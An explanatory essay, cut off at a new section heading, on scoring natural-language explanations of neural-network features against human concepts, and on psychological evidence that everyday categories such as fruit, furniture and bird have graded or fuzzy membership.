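# Judging machine features against human concepts that have no sharp boundaries

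## What is it to judge a machine feature against a human concept?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain what the trained network's parts do, because training doesn't provide an explanation. A common method is to pick one small part, find the inputs that make it active, and describe those inputs in a few words. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as sample descriptions. To check a description such as "legal clauses" against what the part does, a person, or a model standing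 in for one, has to judge what counts as a legal clause.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The neuron is the smallest part that researchers usually label. It multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation. A language model computes this activation again for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

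Many neurons respond to several things that people regard as unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually suspect that the cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons, each as its own weighted combination of neurons, or "direction".

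A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first. Write x for the list of activations in one layer at one token. The first half of the SAE computes a number for each of a large set of units:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second half tries to rebuild x out of those numbers:

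x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction that unit i contributes when it is active. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt x and the total size of the f's. The size penalty drives most of the f's to zero, so a few active units have to account for each token. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 units this way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used up to about 34 million units on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One of these units fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

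Some writers use the word "feature" only for SAE units. In the broad sense, a feature is any unit that gives one number per input, such as a neuron, direction or SAE unit. This sense suits evaluation because the scoring works the same way wherever the number comes from. An explanation of a feature is a short description of the inputs that activate it.

Researchers describe features in words so that people can understand and use them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that if features were well understood, an engineer could watch for a particular one while the network runs, or turn it up or down and get a predictable change in behaviour. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) mentions biased rules of thumb and deception, which might be hard to detect from a model's outputs alone. These uses all depend on the labels being right, and there are far too many features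 for people to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had a language model write the labels and put the cost at $200 per million features. Nobody is going to read a million labels either, so in practice researchers use a score to judge how good they are.

### Two vectors and a score

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly all the ways of computing that score have one form, though they look very different from paper to paper, and fitted 19 earlier studies into it. Researchers run the network on a set of test inputs and record how active the feature is on each. This list is the activation vector, a. For the same inputs, they also record how far the explanation's concept applies, from 0 to 1. This second list is the concept vector, c. The score is some function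 of the two lists. According to Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, an explanation should score highly if it gives people a usable approximation of which inputs make the feature highly active and which do not.

Several popular scores need both lists in yes-or-no form. For the activity, researchers usually set some top percentage of the values to 1 and the rest to 0. For the concept, they round at one half. After that it is a matter of counting inputs:

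- recall = (active and concept applies) ÷ (active)
- precision = (active and concept applies) ÷ (concept applies)
- intersection over union (IoU) = (active and concept applies) ÷ (active or concept applies, or both)

If a and c are lists of 0s and 1s, recall, precision and IoU all have the numerator a · c, the number of places where both lists have a 1. The denominators are Σa for recall, Σc for precision and Σa + Σc − a · c for IoU.

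Oikarinen and colleagues treat the feature's activity as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it, a choice they call arbitrary. Readers who know recall and precision from elsewhere may expect the reverse, with the human concept as the truth and the feature as a detector for it. That swaps the values of recall and precision but leaves IoU unchanged. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation describes the feature badly or that the feature detects the concept poorly. Which of these a researcher concludes depends on whether they took the feature or the concept as fixed.

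Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets. They compare four candidate explanations of the neuron on a test set of six animal pictures.

| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
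| "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Take "dog". The neuron is active on three pictures and two of them show dogs, so recall is 2/3. Both dog pictures make the neuron active, so precision is 2/2. Three pictures either show a dog or make the neuron active, and two do both, so IoU is 2/3. Recall gives "animal" full marks, because every picture that sets the neuron off does show an animal; the bear, the monkey and the flamingo never enter the calculation. Precision gives full marks to "dog" and "cat", which are both too narrow. Only IoU picks out "pet" alone. (Oikarinen and colleagues went on to test 18 such measures for exactly these weaknesses.)

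The example also assumes that "pet" has a sharp boundary. Every entry in the "pet" row is either 0 or 1, although someone could hesitate over whether a monkey is a pet.

### Where the concept vector comes from

The activation vector is easy to get by running the network and recording its activations. The concept vector has to come from human judgment, directly or indirectly.

The oldest of the main methods relies on judgments that people made in advance, for other purposes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. They matched each label to an English word, so a region marked "left front cat leg" became both "cat" and "leg". For every unit in an image network, they found the activation level that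 the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and counted the unit as "on" wherever it exceeded that level. They then computed the IoU between the unit's "on" regions and each concept's labelled regions over the whole dataset, and called the unit a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

That is a low threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best units shown reach an IoU of only 30%, that few units pass 4% even in the network rated most interpretable, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. The method itself accounts for some of the low scores. A unit that is "on" at 0.5% of locations cannot score much above 0.1 against a concept that fills 5% of them, however well the two line up. Bau and colleagues also found that moving the threshold changes how many detectors each network has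 but leaves the ranking of networks stable, and ranking networks was their main use for it. Still, it is generous to say that a unit with an IoU of 0.3 for lamps "detects lamps", because 70% of the area covered by either the unit or the concept belongs to just one of them.

Researchers can also ask people directly. Bau and colleagues did this to check their own method, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. Among units in the network's last convolutional layer that had a sensible human-written label, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the second layer, where units respond to simpler patterns, the figures were 56% and 76%. In that layer, new raters rejected about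 a quarter of the labels that other people had written and approved, a first sign that raters do not all apply a phrase in the same way.

Perhaps the most common human test is still to ask raters about the inputs that activate a feature most. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring recall, because the raters never see an input that leaves the feature inactive. Anyone shown the top pictures for the pets neuron would approve "animal", even though that label is too broad. Researchers limit the inputs to save money. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people rate every input in a full dataset would cost about $600 for one neuron and one explanation. A cheaper fix is to show each rater one input that activates the feature and one that doesn't. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators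 read an explanation and chose which of two texts activated the feature. With explanations from the best method, they were right on an average of 43.67 features out of 50, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

The third source is a language model that takes the rater's place. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), whose work OpenAI was announcing, set the pattern, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, lay out its steps. The network under study, GPT-2 XL, reads 50,000 pieces of text. For each neuron, a much larger model (GPT-4) sees the 20 pieces on which the neuron was most active, with the activations marked, and writes a short explanation. GPT-4 then plays a second role, as simulator: given only the explanation and some text, it predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The predictions, scaled to run from 0 to 1, serve as the concept vector, and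 the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activity,

r = mean of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) ÷ (σₐσ_c)

where ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists and σₐ and σ_c their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that prediction and reality rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. This is simulation scoring. Of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, about one in 300, and OpenAI conceded that the vast majority scored poorly.

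Even after those results, Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) describes the pipeline as the standard way to find out whether an SAE feature responds to a single coherent concept. It has many variants. Paulo and colleagues ask the model only whether a given text would activate the feature, not how strongly. They call this "detection", or "fuzzing" when the question is about particular marked tokens. They chose it because an SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so most of what there is to predict is whether it activates at all. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus grade texts from 0 (the description has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies it).

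People write the instructions and spot-check some of the answers, but otherwise trust the model to apply "transit infrastructure" roughly as they would. Atkinson and Feucht note that Bills and colleagues did check that people prefer the explanations that score well. Feldhus and Kopf remain uneasy, because a high score could reflect a good description or just a simulator that is good at spotting patterns. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) gives that worry some support. With one commercial scorer, simulation scores were higher on stored snippets than on natural stretches of text for 44 of 49 features. The two sets of text also differed in length and make-up, but the paper concludes that the level of a score on such data is weak evidence of how good the explanation is.

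### A share of votes, rounded

For human raters, Oikarinen and colleagues define each entry of the concept vector as the fraction of raters who say the concept is present in the corresponding input, so the definition is graded. If seven out of ten raters see a pet, the entry is 0.7, but it becomes 1 for recall, precision and IoU.

Suppose ten people look at the six pictures, agree on the other five, and split over whether the monkey is a pet. If four say yes, the monkey's entry is 0.4, which rounds to 0, and "pet" gets a perfect IoU of 1. If six say yes, the entry rounds to 1, four pictures now count as pets, and the IoU drops to 0.75. Two changed votes lower the score even though the neuron behaves exactly as before. Correlation can use the unrounded votes, in which case the same two votes lower the score from 0.96 to 0.89. How to round a five–five tie is a matter of convention. *Evaluating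 Neuron Explanations* rounds it up to a yes, while the majority-vote rule in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, from the same group, counts it as a no.

It is also unclear what a number like 0.6 measures. When it comes from raters, it is the share who voted yes. Six of ten raters may have been sure that the concept applied and four equally sure that it didn't, or all ten may have found the case borderline but had to choose yes or no. When it comes from a simulator, it is a guess about how strongly a neuron fires. Neither is obviously the same as the degree to which a monkey is a pet.

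Some concepts avoid these difficulties. One of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, and the standard list of computer characters specifies which characters are Arabic, so they could measure the match without asking anyone. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues chose such features because they were easy to check, and they say that "text concerning fantasy games" would be much harder to define. Templeton and colleagues, who studied more abstract features, acknowledge that it is difficult to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a text.

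The strongest activations of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest several possible reasons: the feature may respond most to central examples and a little to related ideas, activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, the SAE may have separated its features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly off. It can also be unclear whether a single phrase fits a feature's label. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that was active on the words "growing grim about the mouth" and whose automatic label refers to physical actions and states involving force or effort. The paper says the phrase is "arguably not" a physical action, but adds that the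 label may be somewhat inaccurate.

If people's own concept has no sharp boundary at that point, it is hard to say what the feature got wrong. We then have to ask whether a standard with fuzzy boundaries is coherent and, if it is, what a feature would have to do to meet it.

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit matching a human concept will still score badly if the Broden dataset lacks that concept. A larger dataset would fix that, but no dataset of human labels would fix the case OpenAI raised in 2023, in which a neuron represents a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Researchers cannot get a concept vector for it from labels, raters or a model imitating raters. Every candidate explanation may score poorly, just as it would for a neuron that responds to a jumble of unrelated things.

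## How sharp are human concepts?

If the classical view is right and concepts are definitions, rounding a concept vector to 0s and 1s does no harm. A definition lists features that are each necessary (everything in the category has them) and together sufficient (anything that has them all is in the category). For example, an even number is a whole number divisible by two, and every whole number either meets that definition or doesn't. If people disagree about a case, someone has made a mistake or lacks a fact. The philosophers Margolis and Laurence explain that the view is attractive because a single list of features accounts for what a word refers to, how people categorize things with it and how they learn it. They also report that few people hold the view today.

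One reason is that definitions are hard to find. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an online psychology textbook chapter, considers defining a dog as "a four-legged animal that barks". But some dogs have three legs, and one that the chapter describes lost her bark with age. Features that every dog does have, such as blood and breath, don't distinguish dogs from people. Scientists have the same trouble. After Pluto lost its status as a planet in 2006, a number of astronomers refused to use a proposed definition of "planet" because it might have left out Neptune. Still, failing to find a definition doesn't prove much, because people might be following one that they can't put into words, much as they follow rules of grammar. In the 1970s, psychologists instead measured how people sort things.

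### What the members of a category share

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested in 1953 that the things a word covers may be alike only in the way relatives are. A shares one trait with B, and B shares another with C, but no trait is common to the whole family. Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested this in *Family Resemblances*. They chose 20 members of each of six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and recruited 400 students to list their attributes. Each student saw six of the 120 names and had a minute and a half for each, so 20 students worked on each name. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and credited an item with attributes from other items' lists if they plainly applied.

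Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight n, the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance is the sum of the weights of its attributes:

FR(x) = n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + n₃x₃ + …

where xₖ is 1 if the item has attribute k and 0 if it doesn't. If 14 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, say, then "has wheels" adds 14 to the score of each of those vehicles. An attribute that only a sled has adds 1 to the sled's score.

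In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Most of these shared attributes were no use as definitions. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis then compared family resemblance with typicality, meaning how good an example of its category an item is. Rosch had already collected typicality ratings, also published in 1975, by asking people to score on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their "idea or image" of what the category name means. According to Dieciuc (2019), ratings of this kind are still the most common way to measure typicality. Chairs, cars and oranges came top of their lists. Telephones came last among the 20 pieces of furniture, elevators last among the vehicles and olives last among the fruit. Tomatoes ranked 19th as a fruit and 12th as a vegetable. The typicality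 and family resemblance rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

The good examples also have much more in common with one another than the poor ones do. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, and the five least typical shared 2. For fruit, the counts were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suspect that people insist all members of a category must have something in common, even when they can't say what it is, because they are thinking of the good examples. Anyone who labels a feature from the few inputs that activate it most could make the same mistake if those inputs happen to be the typical ones.

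Typical items also belong less to other categories. Another 400 students listed three categories for each item, and the more typical an item was, the more clearly its own category predominated over the others they named (correlations of 0.67 to 0.83). Rosch and Mervis got similar results for family resemblance with photographs of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, although all cars do have many attributes in common. They also made up categories of letter strings, in which they could control the overlap, and found that strings with more family resemblance were easier to learn and were rated more typical.

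These ratings show that people have a graded sense of what makes a good example, but it's less clear what they show about boundaries. People rating the photographs were told to give the worst score to anything that fitted the category very poorly "or is not a member at all", and the instructions for the earlier ratings were very similar. A bad chair and a non-chair could therefore get the same score. Finding out whether the edge of the category is blurred required asking people about membership.

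### Asking the same question twice

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) tested how consistently people judge category membership. Thirty Princeton students saw 540 pairs of an item and a category name, such as apple and fruit, and decided whether each item belonged to the category. They repeated the task in a later session. A separate group of 24 students rated the pairs for typicality on a ten-point scale. The students who judged membership agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. They disagreed about bookends, and they often changed their answers between sessions for items like this one, with intermediate typicality.

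*Concepts Don't Work That Way* quotes a passage reporting that students changed their minds 22% of the time about items between clear members and clear non-members, but less than 3% of the time about the best examples and the clear non-members. The lower rate matters as much as the higher one, because careless students would also have changed their answers about clear examples such as chairs.

*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) reanalysed 482 pairs in 17 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's published data. For 324 of them, about two-thirds, the share of "yes" answers lay between 5% and 95%. Counting all of these as disputed is generous, and McCloskey and Glucksberg picked the items, so two-thirds is not an estimate of the share of borderline cases in daily life. Still, a concept vector built from these students' answers would have fractions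 for most of its entries.

An "unsure" option would be useful in a rating task, but it won't separate the borderline cases from the clear ones. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, describes an experiment in which one group sorted items with "yes" and "no", while a second group chose between "definitely yes", "possibly" and "definitely no". When both groups repeated the task a week later, 83% of answers stayed the same in the first group and only 73% in the second. More options give people more chances to switch, so Hampton also merged "possibly" with "definitely yes", and then with "definitely no". Either way, 84% of answers stayed the same, so people were no more consistent about what is definitely in a category than about what is in it. More than 5% of answers went from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" or back, and 27 of the 28 participants made at least one such switch.

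Some of the wobble could be plain ignorance. Few people know what a euglena is, let alone whether it's an animal. In another study, Hampton asked people who had called an item "intermediate" to choose their reasons from a list. In 25% of cases they said they didn't know enough about the item. The most common choice, at 31%, was that the answer depends on whether one takes the category in a broad or a narrow sense. Ignorance is therefore part of the story, at least as people themselves see it, but not most of it. (Some philosophers hold that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody knows, and such answers can't refute them.)

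### From typicality to the chance of a "yes"

Hampton's main interest in the 1998 reanalysis was whether typicality predicts membership judgments. If people say "yes" when an item is similar enough to their idea of the category, then the share of "yes" answers should be near 0 for very atypical items, climb through the middle of the scale and level off near 1. He fitted a curve of that shape:

P(yes) = Φ(−2.91 + 0.57 × T)

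T is the average typicality rating, which Hampton shifted by a constant for each category because some lists had more true members than others. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability.

| Typicality (T) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of "yes" | 12% | 48% | 86% | 99% |

Predicted and actual shares correlate at 0.93, so typicality ratings from one group of students account for about 86% of the variation in another group's membership decisions. Clear cases, such as whether people will call a car an animal, are easy to predict, but the correlation is still 0.85 among the 324 disputed items alone.

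Psychologists had often used birds as an example of a category with a sharp boundary, and almost everything on McCloskey and Glucksberg's list was clearly a bird or clearly not one. The typicality ratings show the same gap, with few items in the middle, and Hampton concludes that birds follow the same curve as the other categories. On this reading, "bird" looks sharp because few borderline cases exist, and people don't need a definition to classify birds correctly.

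The prediction was far off for 36 items (7.5%). Whales, porpoises and seals got fewer "yes" answers as fish than their typicality suggests, and tomatoes and olives got more as fruit. To find out why, Hampton had 20 students in Chicago go through the lists again with finer options, including "only technically speaking a member" and "technically speaking not a member". For animals, these technical judgments helped to predict the remaining errors. People gave more weight to biology when they decided on membership than when they rated typicality. For artefacts (things that people make), technicalities made no difference, but people were less likely to count an item as a member if they thought it was a better example of something else.

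The students' judgments about what is technically a fish did not reflect an underlying definition either. Tadpoles, sharks, lampreys, stingrays and seahorses each received some votes for being fish "only technically" and some for being "technically not" fish. The students seem to have believed that biology settles whether these animals are fish, but not to have known the answer.

### Prototypes and remembered examples

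Two kinds of model explain why the chance of a "yes" should rise with typicality. In a prototype model, people store a summary of the category, the prototype, which lists characteristic attributes with a weight for each. The similarity of an item x to the prototype is

sim(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where xₖ is again 1 or 0, and people say "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance has the same form, with the number of items that have an attribute as its weight. Here is a toy prototype for "bird", with invented weights in brackets:

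| | Feathers (5) | Wings (3) | Flies (3) | Sings (2) | Nests in trees (1) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Bat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With a threshold of 7, the robin and the penguin are birds and the bat isn't. No single attribute has to be necessary. A robin that can't fly scores 11, so it is still a bird, just as the dog that doesn't bark is still a dog.

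This model gives the same answer every time, so Hampton adds variation. From one occasion to the next, people may picture the item differently, weight the attributes differently or set the threshold slightly higher or lower. An item far above the threshold still passes, but one near it will pass on some days and fail on others, and people will disagree about it for the same reason.

Exemplar models do without the summary. People remember particular things they have met, along with what those things were called, and compare a new item with the lot. In a simplified form of the model that Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978, the similarity between an item x and a remembered example e is

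s(x, e) = qᵐ

where m is the number of attributes on which they differ and q is a number between 0 and 1. The chance that someone calls x a fruit is then

P(fruit) = (total similarity to remembered fruits) ÷ (total similarity to everything remembered)

Suppose someone decides whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable by comparing it with remembered examples on three attributes: whether it is sweet, whether it has seeds and whether people serve it with the main course. A tomato isn't sweet, has seeds and goes with the main course. The person remembers two fruits, an apple and an orange, which are sweet, have seeds and don't go with the main course. They also remember two vegetables, a cucumber, which matches the tomato on all three attributes, and spinach, which differs only in having no seeds. With q = ½, each difference halves an example's contribution, so the apple and the orange contribute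 ¼ each, the cucumber 1 and the spinach ½. The chance that the person calls the tomato a fruit is the fruits' share of the total, 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%. If they also remember a botany teacher calling a pumpkin a fruit, and the pumpkin matches the tomato on all three attributes, the chance rises to 1.5 ÷ 3, or 50%.

Psychologists have argued for decades about which model is more accurate. The answer matters little for the sharpness of concepts because, as Hampton notes, both models make much the same predictions about borderline cases. In both, a boundary is a by-product of similarity, and small differences in what people have seen can move it.

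### A penguin is a bird

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, raise a serious objection to inferring from typicality ratings that a concept is graded. They repeated Rosch's experiments with sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables, but added four categories that are supposed to have strict definitions: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People gave graded ratings for these too, and were quicker to confirm that the good examples belonged. In a further experiment, they asked new participants directly whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. Participants judged "odd number" and the other three to be well defined, but then still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

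Graded typicality doesn't imply graded membership. People rate 34 as a worse example of an even number than 2, though both are equally even. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, Hampton attributes this to people using whatever dimension is available when they have to rank things. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found in 1985 that typicality ratings for ordinary categories reflect resemblance to other members, but also how often people come across the item as a member and how well it serves the category's purpose. "John" is a more typical name for a British man than "Tyrone", as Hampton says, and presumably not because it's more like other names.

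The objection removes most of the support that Rosch and Mervis's results seemed to give to the idea that concepts have blurred boundaries. It weakens McCloskey and Glucksberg's evidence much less, because their students answered yes or no to a question about membership and still changed their minds. People don't change their minds like this about whether 34 is even.

Anyone who judges features against a human concept must also choose whether to measure typicality or membership. Suppose a feature is fully active on robins and half as active on penguins. It matches a concept vector that records how typical a bird each animal is, but if the vector records whether each animal is a bird, the penguin should get a 1 and the feature's activation is too low. Raters can give either kind of number, depending on how the question is worded.

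### One scale or two?

Osherson and Smith (1997) and Kamp and Partee (1995) argued that typicality and degree of membership need separate explanations. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, sets out their arguments and replies to them. Everyone agrees that robins and penguins are birds, so both have a degree of membership of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but robins are more typical. Osherson and Smith add that typicality may have no upper limit, whereas membership stops at 1. For example, someone who is already clearly a bully becomes a more typical one by growing more aggressive and hateful. Osherson and Smith infer that different mental processes underlie typicality and membership.

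Kamp and Partee started from a problem in fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree. If a tomato is a fruit to degree 0.5, then "it's a fruit and it isn't a fruit" is also half true. They proposed defining M, the degree of membership, as the share of permissible ways of drawing the line that put the item inside the category. If people could reasonably start calling a man tall anywhere between 170 and 180 cm, a man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2. Every permissible line for "bird" includes both robins and penguins, so M is the same for both, and typicality needs a separate measure.

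Hampton's reply is that two measures can behave very differently and still depend on one quantity. A teacher can award pass or fail and a detailed mark from the same exam. Notes on a piano get higher and higher all the way up the keyboard, and everyone agrees that both of two notes near the top are high, but the judgment "that's a high note" still depends on pitch. In the same way, Hampton lets both T and M depend on similarity S to the prototype. T keeps rising with S. M stays at 0 up to a lower limit L, then climbs to 1 at an upper limit H and stays there. One formula with this shape is

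- M = 2[(S − L) ÷ (H − L)]² in the lower half of the range from L to H
- M = 1 − 2[(H − S) ÷ (H − L)]² in the upper half

In the toy example, let L be 6 and H be 8. The bat, at 6, has M = 0. The penguin, at 8, and the robin, at 14, both have M = 1, although the robin is far more typical. An imaginary creature with feathers and a song but none of the other attributes scores 7 and is a bird to degree 0.5. L and H are as vague as the threshold itself, and Hampton doesn't suppose that they have exact values in anyone's head.

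Hampton also uses Kamp and Partee's argument against them. The permissible ways of drawing the line for tallness are obvious, because anyone who counts one man as tall must also count every taller man as tall. But students classed tomatoes and avocados as fruits more often than pumpkins and olives, and no measurement like height puts those four in order. Hampton thinks only similarity to the prototype can, which would mean that typicality and membership share a source after all.

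This shows that one scale could underlie both measures, but not that it does. The 1998 curve is the best evidence that it does, and the best evidence against it is any case in which A is the more typical example but B is more likely to be a member. The whales and tomatoes come close to that. Lance Rips looked for such cases in experiments from 1989, which Hampton discusses at length. In one, Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across a set of such puzzles, 69% of answers rated the object as more similar to the fixed-size thing, such as the quarter, but 63% classed it as the variable one, such as the pizza. Hampton answers that a coin may simply have a higher threshold than a pizza. In another experiment, chemicals made a bird-like creature look like an insect. People found it more similar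 to an insect but more likely to be a bird. A different threshold can't explain that result, and Hampton accepts that such stories may break the usual link between similarity and membership, though he has doubts about how Rips ran the experiment.

Rips and others take this as a sign that people care more about an underlying nature than about looks. But when Hampton described an animal that had zebra parents but looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet, only a third of his participants called it a zebra.

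One scale therefore seems a fair approximation for furniture and vegetables and a rougher one for fish. It fails for odd numbers, but Hampton leaves concepts with explicit definitions, such as "prime number" and "grandmother", outside the theory. White hair and home-baked cookies make a grandmother more typical, but any woman with a grandchild is a grandmother.

### Animals and artefacts

If typicality ratings can't settle whether membership is graded, a better method is to ask people to rate both and explain the difference to them. In *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, Kalish (1992) explained the difference to 19 students, then had them rate how typical each item was and, separately, to what degree it belonged to the category. The scale had seven steps plus a separate box at each end, so for a bat, say, students could answer "not at all a bird" or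 "completely a bird" instead of giving a degree. All the items were atypical, such as a policewoman or a househusband, both rated on the category "female".

For "female", about 80% of the membership answers were in the end boxes, compared with 46% of the typicality answers, so the students treated the two questions differently. They gave significantly more graded answers about animals than about "female", and many more about artefacts. Answers also differed widely within a category. For example, fewer than 10% of the membership answers for hummingbirds were graded, compared with 40% for penguins.

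That last figure is a problem for anyone who uses the penguin as an example of full membership. Some people may really think of penguins as not quite birds, but Kalish worries that typicality influenced the membership ratings, since the two sets of answers showed a similar pattern across the categories. If "female" has a sharp boundary, as he assumed, then about a fifth of answers will be graded even for a sharp concept.

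His second study avoided the problem by asking about disagreements. Twenty students read that two people had come across, for instance, a strange-looking animal, which John said was a lizard and Jane said wasn't. The students were asked whether one of them must be wrong or whether people could legitimately disagree. For numbers, shapes and sexes, they nearly always said that somebody must be wrong. They accepted more disagreement about animals (20% did for dogs and 42% for lizards), more still about artefacts such as tools and chairs, and most of all about "red", "tall" and "funny". This order matches the first study, although this time nobody had to understand the word "typicality". Each study had only about 20 students, so the exact percentages could easily be off.

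The reasons for doubt also seem to differ between artefacts and animals. Malt notes that artefacts tend to be unclear cases because neighbouring categories overlap. A television, for example, could be furniture or an electrical appliance. With animals, many of Kalish's pilot participants thought that the two speakers might be using different criteria, one going by looks and the other by biology. Each criterion might give a sharp answer by itself, so a rater who knows that the question is about biology could find a whale easier to classify than any rater would find a bookend.

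### Typicality on the day

Barsalou doubted that there is a fixed scale of typicality. He reported in 1987 that a group's average typicality ratings are very reliable, at above 0.90, but that two individuals' ratings correlate at only 0.3 to 0.6, and one person's ratings on two occasions at about 0.8. He suggested that people put a concept together each time from whatever the context and recent experience bring to mind, rather than looking up a finished one, so what counts as a good example shifts with the situation. People even judge some examples better than others in categories they make up on the spot, such as "things to take on a camping trip".

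Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested whether people categorize things inconsistently because the context is unclear. They told one group to sort things as officials would if they had to apply an import tax on tools or furniture fairly, and another to put things where most people would expect to find them. A third group got no context. The first two groups changed their answers as often as the third. Hampton thinks the remaining inconsistency is mostly random variation in what people retrieve from memory. If he is right, better instructions are unlikely to sharpen a concept vector, but averaging over many answers may help somewhat.

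### Which concepts have degrees

The evidence supports a rough sorting by kind of concept:

| Kind of concept | Examples | Graded membership? | Graded typicality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities that come in amounts | tall, red, funny | Yes | Yes, though "tall" has no best example |
| Artefacts, foods and activities | furniture, vegetable, sport | Yes | Yes |
| Animals | bird, fish, lizard | At the edges, and less than for artefacts | Yes |
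| Concepts with an explicit definition | odd number, triangle, grandmother | Hardly at all | Yes |

No row has a "no" in both columns. "Inanimate" or an arbitrary list of codes might qualify, but Hampton suspects that very few open-ended categories lack measurable differences in typicality. Even Arabic script, which has a sharp boundary because a standard lists its characters, may well have letters that readers find more typical than others. A concept vector for a sharply bounded concept like this should still contain 0s and 1s, because typicality ratings would only blur the boundary. Using only 0s and 1s for "furniture", however, would discard real differences between items.

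However, researchers seldom label features with single nouns. Most of these experiments used common nouns and American students, and none tested anything like "references to the 1980s". A longer phrase might be sharper or vaguer than its parts, and Hampton's work on combined concepts suggests that we can't tell which from the parts alone. In one of his studies, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and 60% called it a vegetable, but everybody agreed that it belonged to "fruits or vegetables". People will also say that a tent isn't a dwelling and then accept it as a dwelling that isn't a building. Hampton thinks people merge the two prototypes into a new one, so that "fruits or vegetables" comes to mean something like "fresh produce". Researchers who need a concept vector for a label containing "or" will therefore have to ask raters about the whole phrase.

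## When raters disagree, is it error or part of the concept?

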